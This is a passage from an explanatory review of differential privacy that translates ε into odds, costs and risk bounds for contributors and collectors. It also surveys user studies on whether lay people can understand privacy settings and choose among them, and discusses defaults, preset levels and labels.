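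In the central model, the stated limit can be much higher than the real one. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, examine the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which had an ε of 10.6 and a δ of one in ten billion. By the usual conversion, the release could raise an attacker's chance of guessing a fact about someone by more than 99 percentage points. They use the whole privacy curve instead of one point on it and get a limit of 52 points. For a disease that one person in 10,000 has, their limit is below 0.001 points, while the odds rule with ε = 10.6 would allow a rise from 0.01% to about 80%.

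In a local yes/no survey, every report from the standard randomiser changes the odds on the contributor's true answer by a factor of exactly e^ε, so contributors can't count on the typical privacy loss being smaller than the worst case.

The two models also differ in what an attacker needs to know. Suppose Ben is one of 1,000 people who answer a yes/no question at ε = 2, each equally likely to say "yes" or "no". In the local model, anyone who sees Ben's report can guess his answer with 88% accuracy. In the central model, the collector publishes the number of "yes" answers with Laplace noise. Someone who knows the other 999 answers can subtract them and guess Ben's with 82% accuracy. Without those answers, an attacker is right only about 51% of the time, because uncertainty about everybody else hides Ben's answer. However, anyone can see the published count, while Ben's local report may never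 leave the collector's server.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) point out in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that, in the central model, the add-or-remove definition lets the odds between two possible values of a record change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 2, that is a factor of 55, rather than the 7.4 that e^ε would give.

### What a daily ε of 0.5 adds up to

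A setting of 0.5, which looks cautious in the table above, protects less when reports are repeated. Suppose Anna's phone reports every day whether she has some long-term illness, with fresh noise each time. The ε values add up, and an observer gains evidence with each report. The next table assumes the observer starts with a 50% belief that she has the illness. Its last column shows how often the observer would be right by going with the majority of her reports, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

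| Period | Total ε | Highest possible belief | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.5 | 62.2% | 62% |
| One week | 3.5 | 97.1% | 75% |
| 30 days | 15 | over 99.9999% | 91% |
| One year | 182.5 | practically 100% | over 99.999% |

After a week, the limit is much worse than the typical outcome. An observer reaches 97.1% only if all seven reports agree, which happens in fewer than 4% of weeks. After a year the difference no longer matters, because the observer will almost certainly know the answer.

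If Anna wanted a total ε of 1 for the whole year, her daily ε would have to be 0.0027. Her phone would then send her true answer 50.07% of the time, and the collector would learn almost nothing from any one day. If her answer doesn't change, the phone would do better to send one report at ε = 1, or to keep sending the same noisy answer. An answer that changes, such as where she was that day, is harder to protect, because the reports together can reveal her routine even though each may reveal little about its own day.

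Simple addition is always safe, but it can be too pessimistic. Kazan and colleagues consider a series of results with an ε of 0.05 each and an attacker who starts at 50%. By simple addition, the limit on the attacker's belief passes 80% after 28 results. Under the most precise rule they compare, which allows the limit to fail with a probability of 5%, this takes 96 results. No accounting rule would help much with the daily reports above, because the majority alone reveals the truth about Anna.

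### Starting from a tolerable risk

A contributor could also start from the risk and work back to ε. If an observer's belief is now p and should not rise above r, the odds rule gives

ε = ln( r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r)) )

Keeping an observer's suspicion from rising from 10% to above 20% requires an ε of at most 0.81. The limit is 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%, and 1.65 for a rise from 1% to 5%. A contributor who worries about several observers has to use the smallest of the limits for those observers. Each limit applies to the ε of a single report, or to the total ε if the contributor sends more than one.

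Pathiraja and Reiter propose a similar method for agencies with a trusted collector. Their example is a study of 1,095 people, about half of whom have Crohn's disease. In the population, only about one person in 800 has it. Someone who learns that Anna is in the study can therefore raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 50% before the agency publishes anything, and no choice of ε for the results prevents this. (The same is true of a local survey of patients.)

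The agency then decides how much further its results may multiply the odds. In the example, it accepts a factor of 5 for observers who already draw this conclusion from Anna's participation and a factor of 2 for those who draw none. In this setting, a factor of B requires an ε of half the natural logarithm of B, which gives 0.80 and 0.35. The agency uses the smaller value for everybody. The factors 5 and 2 are only illustrations, so an agency must still choose its own. That choice is also difficult, although a tolerable change in odds is easier to discuss than ε.

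In an example by Kazan and colleagues, a government agency publishes monthly statistics about a secure database. It doesn't want the probability that any observer assigns to a given person having access to rise by more than 20 percentage points over a year. If nobody can guess what observers already believe, the agency can apply this limit to every starting probability, which requires a total ε of 0.81. If the monthly values of ε are simply added together, each month can have 0.068. A more precise rule for combining them, with a small allowance for failure, permits about 0.135 per month.

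*How Much Is Enough?* (Lee and Clifton, 2011) shows how much the risk at a given ε can depend on the data. In its example, a school has four students, one of whom has been on academic probation. The school wants to publish the average number of days that the other three were absent. An attacker knows that the four students missed 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, but not which of them was on probation. A blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, and the school wants to keep the attacker's confidence in any guess below one third.

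For n students and a maximum confidence of ρ, Lee and Clifton get

ε ≤ (Δf/Δv) · ln( (n − 1)ρ / (1 − ρ) )

Δf is the sensitivity that sets the amount of noise, and Δv is the largest difference between the averages that the attacker considers possible. Leaving out the student with 10 absences gives an average of 2, and leaving out the student with 1 absence gives 5, so Δv is 3. With Δf = 17/6, the limit on ε is 0.38. If the school publishes the median instead, the possible results are only 2 and 3, so the same formula gives a limit of 1.62, and a more exact calculation raises it to 2.77.

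The same students, attacker and tolerable risk lead to values of ε that differ by a factor of four or more. Lee and Clifton conclude that ε is a relative rather than absolute measure of privacy. To apply their method, someone must know the query and all the data the attacker might consider possible. A trusted collector may know this, but a contributor choosing a setting on a phone does not. The local model makes the problem easier, because a report depends on only one person's data and the survey designer fixes the possible answers in advance.

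### Putting a price on the risk

Hsu and colleagues translate ε into money. Let E be the expected cost of the harm that a person might suffer from a study if they stay out of it. Taking part can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε. If the harm depends on their participation only through the published result, it can also multiply the expected cost by at most e^ε. Taking part therefore adds at most

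(e^ε − 1)·E

and a rational person would want at least this much as compensation. The comparison is with a study that uses a dummy record in the person's place, so it also works in the local model, where a device could send a report based on a default answer.

One example is a study of smokers who fear that their health insurer will find out they smoke. Smokers pay $1,274 more for insurance on average. Suppose a smoker thinks there is a 20% chance that the insurer will find out even if she stays out of the study, perhaps because somebody sees her smoking in the street. Her expected cost if she stays out, E, is then 0.2 × $1,274, or $254.80. Taking part can add at most $27 to that at ε = 0.1, $165 at ε = 0.5 and $438 at ε = 1. At ε = 2 the formula gives $1,628, which is more than the $1,274 she could lose, so the bound is no longer useful.

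The researchers in the example have $30,000 and want to estimate the share of smokers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. They could do this with about 20,000 people at ε = 0.0083. Each would want $2.13, for a total of about $42,000. Hsu and colleagues found no combination of ε and sample size that would meet this target within the budget.

The result depends heavily on the smoker's estimate of a 20% chance that the insurer finds out. If she put that chance at 1%, E would be $12.74 and she would accept $22 at ε = 1 instead of $438. As with the odds rule, a given ε is most costly, in absolute terms, for people who are already exposed. E can also rise with each earlier study a person has joined.

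This is probably the most natural translation for someone deciding whether to take part, since it starts from a harm they fear. But they have to guess how likely that harm is and put a price on it, which is hard for something like losing a friend. They also have to decide which harms the study could cause. Hsu and colleagues give an asteroid impact as an example of a harm to leave out, because including it would make the cost of taking part look absurdly high. The formula also doesn't cover harm that comes directly from being on the list of participants, even though that may be the main worry in a survey of HIV patients.

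### Comparing people in the same dataset

Another approach is to show who in a dataset stands out. Zhu and Castro Fernandez define a relative disclosure risk indicator. For a count with Laplace noise, a person's indicator is 1/ε plus the change in the true count when the collector removes their record. In the paper's example, the collector counts how many of three patients have a disease, and only patient C has it.

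| ε | Patients A and B | Patient C | Lowest divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 101 | 0.99 |

The indicators get larger as ε falls, so they are useful only for comparing people, not for measuring absolute risk. A collector that wanted a ratio of at least 0.9 would choose ε = 0.1. In a study with 56 participants, those who saw the indicators chose ε more consistently than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that their choices were better, since there was no correct ε to compare them with.

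Contributors can't use this method themselves. The indicators depend on everyone's true data, so a trusted collector must keep them secret. Even the ε that the collector chooses using the indicators can leak information unless the collector adds noise to the selection. In the local model, the collector doesn't have the true data, so it can't calculate the indicators.

### What a contributor would need to know

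With a few additional facts, a contributor could work out most of what a chosen ε means for them, though no single number can replace ε for everybody.

| Fact | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Whether ε covers one report, one day or all reports | Collector |
| Whether the device or the server adds the noise, and who sees the reports | Collector |
| How often a guesser would be right, given the question and the randomiser | Collector |
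| How common each answer is in the population | Collector, if earlier surveys exist |
| What other collectors have received on the same subject | The contributor's device, if it keeps a record across services |
| What an employer, insurer or relative already suspects | Contributor, in part |
| How much harm a correct guess would do | Contributor |

Kazan and colleagues give an example of how a collector could explain some of this without mentioning ε. Employees answer a survey about whether their manager supports them, and the manager sees only noisy totals with an ε of 0.1. Suppose the manager suspects, with a probability of 50%, that one employee did not praise them. After the manager sees the totals, that probability will stay between about 47% and 53%, even if the manager knows that everyone else praised them. The guarantee in the example also has a small δ, so this holds with a probability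 of at least 99%. The company could tell employees how little the manager's suspicion is likely to change.

For the exam survey, the collector could tell Anna that her phone will answer once, and that someone who now thinks there is a 20% chance she cheated will put the chance between 13% and 29% after seeing the answer. It couldn't tell her whether 29% would be enough for her school to investigate.

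## Whether people can choose a setting that fits their wishes

A contributor who knows what a setting means still has to pick one. If Anna hears that ε = 0.5 could raise a suspicion from 20% to 29%, she might weigh that against the value of the survey, or she might just pick the first option. The choice is worth having only if she roughly understands what ε does, bases her choice on it, and gets a result that fits what she wants. Researchers have tested these conditions on lay people, but mostly separately, and mostly with an ε that the researchers had picked.

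### Picking a spinner

In a 2017 experiment, Bullek and colleagues let people choose a setting in the local model. They had 228 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk answer sensitive questions using a spinner, which told them either to answer truthfully or to give a fixed answer. Each person tried three spinners, which had different chances of landing on the truth and therefore different values of ε. For the last question, which was very sensitive, everyone chose which spinner to use. According to *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, 75% chose the spinner that hid their answers most, 5% chose the middle one and 20% chose the one that hid them least.

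Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth (2024), in *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, write that the spinners enabled participants to rank the settings correctly by how much protection they gave. But participants who chose the weakest protection mostly said they did so because they wanted to respond truthfully and disliked being told by a spinner to lie, not because they cared little about privacy.

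This choice may have suited them because they wanted to answer honestly. The collector corrects for the noise, so the choice would suit them less if they believed that false answers spoil the survey. Using a phone that adds the noise automatically might feel less like lying than using a spinner, but the experiment didn't test that.

The few people who choose weak protection have a large effect on the result. Suppose 1,000 people split in the same proportions over ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. With the best weights, the 200 people at ε = 1 contribute more than 90% of the precision. If they chose ε = 1 because they dislike giving false answers, this could bias a survey about cheating, since they may cheat less than others.

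### Low, moderate or high noise

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*, let people choose between noise levels labelled low, moderate and high. In the second of their two experiments, 295 people from Mechanical Turk saw step-by-step illustrations of one of three systems: central, local, or local with shuffling. They then clicked a button for each noise level to see a map of the combined location data at that level. Finally, they imagined that somebody wanted to know where they park, and picked a noise level for each of four uses. Two uses served the public, such as planning disabled parking, and two were commercial, such as advertising.

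Each level received about a third of the choices. This even split could mean that people want different things, or that many clicked at random.

Two of the comprehension questions asked how the noise level affects privacy and accuracy. Only 41% to 50% of people answered one correctly, depending on the system they had seen, which Xiong and colleagues call worse than chance. On the other, 66% to 71% were right. However, 73 people had picked the first option on every comprehension question. That option was wrong for the question with the lower score and correct for the other, so their answers widened the gap between the two scores. The published rates imply that about 60% of everyone else got each question right. That is only slightly better than guessing, in a sample where most people had some experience with information technology.

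Xiong and colleagues dropped the 73, along with anyone who answered fewer than two of the four questions correctly, and analysed the choices of the remaining 217. People picked high noise more often for commercial uses (40% of the time) than for public ones (29%). One participant wrote that disability "is very private and needs the maximum amount of privacy", while others wanted accurate data so that there would be enough disabled parking.

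People who had learned that a company would receive their true location chose about the same amount of noise as people who had learned that their own phone would hide it first. Only 53 participants gave usable reasons for their choices, while many others wrote "good" or explained that noise is unwanted sound.

People distinguished between the systems better when they could compare them. In the first experiment, 300 people saw all three systems and rated their privacy on a scale from 1 to 7. The local model averaged 5.7 and the central model 4.6. In the second experiment, each person saw only one system, and the average rating was 5.8 or 5.9 for every system. A contributor who sees a single setting may therefore approve of it whatever it is, which supports showing several side by side. Even with the comparison, only about half of the people in the first experiment knew that, in the local model,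 a third party that received the app's data would not see their real location.

### Odds instead of ε

Explanations work better when they describe consequences instead of the mechanism. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication*, people were more willing to share data under the local model than under the central one, but only when the description said whether they had to trust the company, not when it explained how the noise works.

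*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) explained the consequences of particular values of ε to 963 adults in the United States. Participants imagined that their employer wanted to know whether they felt supported by their manager. In the scenario, they did not feel supported, and the manager might retaliate on finding out. The company would add Laplace noise to the number of "no" answers before showing it to the manager. Each participant saw one of four values of ε (0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4).

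One group read a statement of the odds. At ε = 0.5, they read that 39 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered "no" if they did not take part, and 61 out of 100 if they did. A second group read the same statement next to a picture of 100 small reports, some coloured. A third group saw ten example results instead, five for taking part and five for not taking part.

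The odds come from a simple model in which the manager knows that everybody else answered "yes". The true number of "no" answers is therefore 0 or 1, and the manager guesses 1 if the noisy number is above one half. Nanayakkara and colleagues say that their method can also explain ε in the local model, although they tested it only in the central model. The last column of the table shows what people would be told in the local model, assuming that the manager sees the employee's own noisy answer and believes it.

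| ε | Central model: manager suspects a "no" if the employee stays out / takes part | Local model: manager suspects a "no" if the true answer is "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 / 52 in 100 | 48 / 52 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 39 / 61 | 38 / 62 |
| 2 | 18 / 82 | 12 / 88 |
| 4 | 7 / 93 | 2 / 98 |

To test their understanding, people answered two true-or-false questions: whether taking part made the manager more likely to suspect them, and whether it more than doubled that likelihood. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as great with the written statement as with the example results, and 7.6 times as great with the statement and picture. People who saw the example results did worse than even a comparison group who read about a survey with no privacy protection. People with better number skills scored higher.

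People who read an explanation that gave the odds were more likely to feel that they had enough information than those who read an older description that didn't mention ε. But they were no more confident in their understanding of the protection or in their decision.

Participants' decisions about sharing did depend on ε. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81, so going from 0.1 to 4 cut the odds by more than half. Someone with a two-in-three chance of sharing at 0.1 would have slightly less than an even chance at 4. No participant saw more than one value, so the effect can't come from people noticing that the number had changed.

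The example results produced the worst understanding but the greatest willingness to share, higher than with either version of the odds. This is worrying because a collector that judged explanations only by how much data they brought in would pick the one people understood least.

Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, looked for the highest ε that people would accept. Their 311 participants, most of whom lived in the United Kingdom, imagined giving a non-profit organisation either their medical records for research or 30 days of chat messages for a free language-learning app. Each decided 225 times whether to share. They saw a risk in the form "In 1 out of 100 cases data misuse can occur" rather than ε itself. The researchers had calculated this risk from an ε between 0.01 and 10 and the number of people in the dataset.

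Refusals rose steadily with ε. Half of the answers were "share" at an ε of 1.12 overall, 2.09 for medical records and 0.17 for chats. Weiss and colleagues conclude that people find their chats more sensitive than their medical records. They may be right, but the two requests also differed in purpose, and people may think that medical research matters more than a language app.

A local collector couldn't use these thresholds. In the formula behind them, risk falls as the dataset grows, so the accepted ε for medical records rises from 0.08 with 1,000 people to 5.93 with ten million. But a local collector sees Anna's own report, and having more people in the dataset doesn't hide it. At ε = 5.93, her phone would answer a yes/no question truthfully 99.7% of the time.

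Weiss and colleagues also estimated a threshold for each participant from the yes/no answers alone. A collector could use this method to find a suitable ε for someone without mentioning ε, though few contributors would be willing to answer 225 questions.

### Whether the choice fits the person

People's choices can depend on ε without matching their wishes. To test this, Franzen and colleagues checked whether people who worry more about privacy share less. Their 378 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, first filled in a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns. They then imagined that a car-sharing company had asked them to donate their trip data to help improve the city's infrastructure. The researchers fixed ε at 0.1, so participants could only accept or refuse.

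Each participant saw one of five screens. The simplest said only that the method protects privacy, and another gave the risk in words. The most elaborate had two halves, one for refusing and one for donating. Each half contained 100 circles, and the number of coloured ones showed how likely an outsider was to guess correctly that the person had visited some place. At the start, this was 20 without a donation and 22 with one. People could move a slider to change the starting risk, which the screen described by how busy the place was, since it is easy to guess that somebody has been to a very popular one. (The other two screens had either the slider or the circles, but not both.)

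People's choices clearly matched their concerns only on the combined screen. People who donated there had an average concern of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those who refused averaged 6.3. On the other screens, the gap was at most 0.2. In a model fitted to the answers, the chance of donating on the combined screen fell from 99% for the least concerned people to 36% for the most concerned. Donation rates were between 63% and 72% on all five screens, with no significant differences, so explaining the risk didn't seem to discourage people from donating.

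This is the best evidence that a good display helps people act on their own wishes, but it has weaknesses. Only 71 people saw the combined screen. When asked afterwards what the risk of donating had been, participants answered around 50% on average for every screen, although the right answer was 22%. On average, people who had seen the figure did no better than people who hadn't. About a quarter of those who saw the circles without a slider couldn't say correctly whether they had agreed to donate.

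It is also unclear whether worried people should have refused. At ε = 0.1, donating added only two percentage points to the risk, which someone very concerned about privacy could reasonably accept. In a preliminary study, Franzen and colleagues used a starting risk of 50%, which donating raised to 53%. Participants saw 53% as a very high risk and overlooked how little donating added. If the same thing happened in the main study, the worried people refused because of a risk they would have faced without donating.

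Weiss and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire and found a much weaker match. People more concerned about privacy accepted a smaller ε, but the correlation was only −0.16, so concern accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the ε people accepted.

A questionnaire about privacy in general is a crude measure of what someone wants from one survey. A more direct test would ask people what risk they could tolerate, let them choose an ε, and compare the two. For example, someone might say that an observer who now sees a 20% chance that they cheated should not end up above 30%. By the odds rule, that allows an ε of up to 0.54. Picking 0.5 from a menu would fit this wish, but picking 1 would not, because the observer's estimate could reach 40%. None of the five teams made this comparison.

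### Real control or the appearance of it

The table shows how little of this research concerns settings that people chose for themselves.

| Study | People | Model | Who set the level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullek and colleagues | 228 | Local | Participants | One of three spinners |
| Xiong and colleagues, second experiment | 295 | Central, local or shuffled | Participants | Low, moderate or high noise |
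| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 963 | Central | Researchers, ε from 0.1 to 4 | Share or not |
| Weiss and colleagues | 311 | Central | Researchers, ε from 0.01 to 10 | Share or not, 225 times |
| Franzen and colleagues | 378 | Central | Researchers, ε = 0.1 | Donate or not |

Only 70 of the 217 people in the final analysis by Xiong and colleagues had seen the local model. The two studies closest to personalised local privacy therefore cover about 300 people together, and neither told participants how much a given privacy level would help someone guess their answer. The studies that did explain this risk let people choose only whether to share.

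A hopeful reading of these results is that earlier studies mostly found confusion because they used poor explanations, and that a menu with good ones would give people a real choice. People could rank the spinners, they understood odds much better than examples, and they became less willing to share as ε rose. With circles and a slider, their decisions matched their concerns.

*SoK* (Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a review of 27 usability studies, offers some support for this view. It finds that pictures and interactive displays generally work better than text alone. In Wen and colleagues' study of the local model, drawings of lottery balls helped people understand the noise better than text or tables did. (The review gives the number of participants as 228 in one place and 28 in another.) Sliders have also helped people choose ε, but the 16 people tested were clinical researchers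 with statistical training who were setting ε for a whole dataset.

The review also contains reasons for doubt. In interviews with 30 people about metaphors such as blurred portraits, several afterwards believed that the data would be completely anonymous. Some people who tried the spinners took more risks with their data even though they understood how the spinners worked. Dibia and colleagues still list it as an open question whether end users can understand differential privacy at all. They add that all the studies took place in the United States or Europe, that most of those with lay people recruited them on paid websites, and that the results are hard to compare because each team measured understanding in its own way.

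A menu that people can't interpret may give them only the appearance of control. Nanayakkara and colleagues use the term "privacy theater" for presenting meaningless protection as meaningful. Offering a choice could make this worse, because people who choose may feel responsible for the result. In the experiments by Brandimarte and colleagues, feeling in control was enough to make people disclose more.

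People easily agree to privacy policies they haven't understood. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), 293 parents considered a learning app for children, read its policy in one of six designs and took a quiz. Three of the designs sent parents who scored below 80% back to read the policy again. In the other three, 97.3% of the parents who scored below 80% consented anyway. A collector could likewise ask contributors a question or two before accepting a large ε. This would slow people down, and some would give up, but it would identify the contributors who understood the setting.

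People seem unable to choose a setting that fits their wishes when they see only a number or a label. That conclusion is less convincing when they see odds. An employee who refuses to take part because the manager would have an 82 in 100 chance of guessing right doesn't need to know that ε is 2. The employee has responded to the consequence that matters, provided the odds were calculated correctly from ε.

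### Preset levels and defaults

*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication* argues that end users are unlikely to choose ε by working out how the mechanism behaves. They are more likely to rely on experts to judge the values and on accessible explanations of the consequences. Similarly, few people read privacy policies, but experts sometimes expose the bad ones. With preset levels, such as the low, medium and high privacy that Jorgensen and colleagues imagined, experts would set the values and users would choose a level based on its explained consequences.

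The nine-level menu that Du and colleagues suggest for repeated reports combines windows of 40, 120 or 200 time slots with budgets of 1.5, 1 or 0.5. These levels can't all be ranked from less to more private, because the safer choice can depend on how long the event or pattern someone wants to hide lasts. For a single event of at most 40 slots, a budget of 0.5 over 40 slots is safer than 1.5 over 200, since it limits the total ε for that event to 0.5 instead of 1.5. For a pattern that lasts 200 slots, the second level is safer, since it still limits the total to 1.5, while the first allows 0.5 in each of five successive windows, or 2.5 in all. To pick the right level, people would have to know how long what they want to hide lasts, and the menu would have to include a question about it in words.

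Neither paper tested its menu on users. Their experiments used randomly drawn settings, so they show what a collector could do with such choices but not whether people would choose sensibly. The spinner and noise-button experiments are better evidence of how people use a short menu, but their results differ. Hardly anyone chose the middle spinner, while a third of the choices in the noise-button experiment were for moderate noise.

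A label can also mislead people about its direction. More noise gives more privacy, but a higher ε gives less, so a button marked only "high" could mean high or low privacy. Even a button marked "high privacy" can mislead, because the protection depends on the ε assigned to it. If a collector assigned values of 4, 8 and 16 to high, medium and low privacy, the order would be correct, but even at the strictest level a device would answer a yes/no question truthfully 98% of the time. People who chose "high" would reasonably but wrongly think they were well protected. Leaving the numbers to an expert who works for the collector creates this risk.

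People who don't choose get the default ε, which Jorgensen and colleagues set at 1. None of the five studies of lay people varied the default, so its effect on the choice of ε is unknown, but it could be large. The 73 people who always picked the first option made up a quarter of their study's sample. In Franzen and colleagues' study, the average decision took between 16 and 24 seconds, and fewer than one in five people opened the second tab of the explanation. Paid workers may hurry more than most people, but someone booking a car is probably in a hurry too.

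In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 540 want an ε of 0.1, 370 want 0.5 and 90 want 1. If a random quarter of them leave the default in place regardless of what they want, a rough calculation with the best weights puts the standard error from noise at 4.9 percentage points for a default of 1 and 8.1 points for a default of 0.1. The collector therefore has a strong reason to prefer a default of 1. But about 135 of the people who leave it in place would have wanted 0.1, and they get ten times that ε. A default of 0.1 gives some people more privacy than they wanted, which reduces accuracy but leaves nobody with less privacy than they wanted. The collector could also have no default and make everyone pick a level, but people in a hurry might take whichever comes first.

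### What to put on a label

A standard label, stating the same facts for every system, would make it harder for a collector to call a weak setting "high privacy". *We Need a Standard* (2025) asked experts what such a label should contain. Four thought ε was very important for the general public, four thought it was somewhat important, and two thought it was unimportant because it was too technical. Seven thought it was very important for data analysts.

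The experts agreed most about the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee covers one report, one day or everything a person ever sends. Those who discussed measurements of privacy on real data also found them useful for both groups, partly because such measurements feel more concrete than abstract mathematics. These are experts' opinions about what the public needs, so contributors might still misread the finished label.

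The agreement about the unit is notable because Dibia and colleagues found that most studies with end users had left it out and explained only ε or differential privacy in general. A contributor who understands the odds at ε = 1 could still choose badly without knowing how often the phone will report. For Apple's earlier system, a label would have had to give the daily total as well as the ε of a single transmission.
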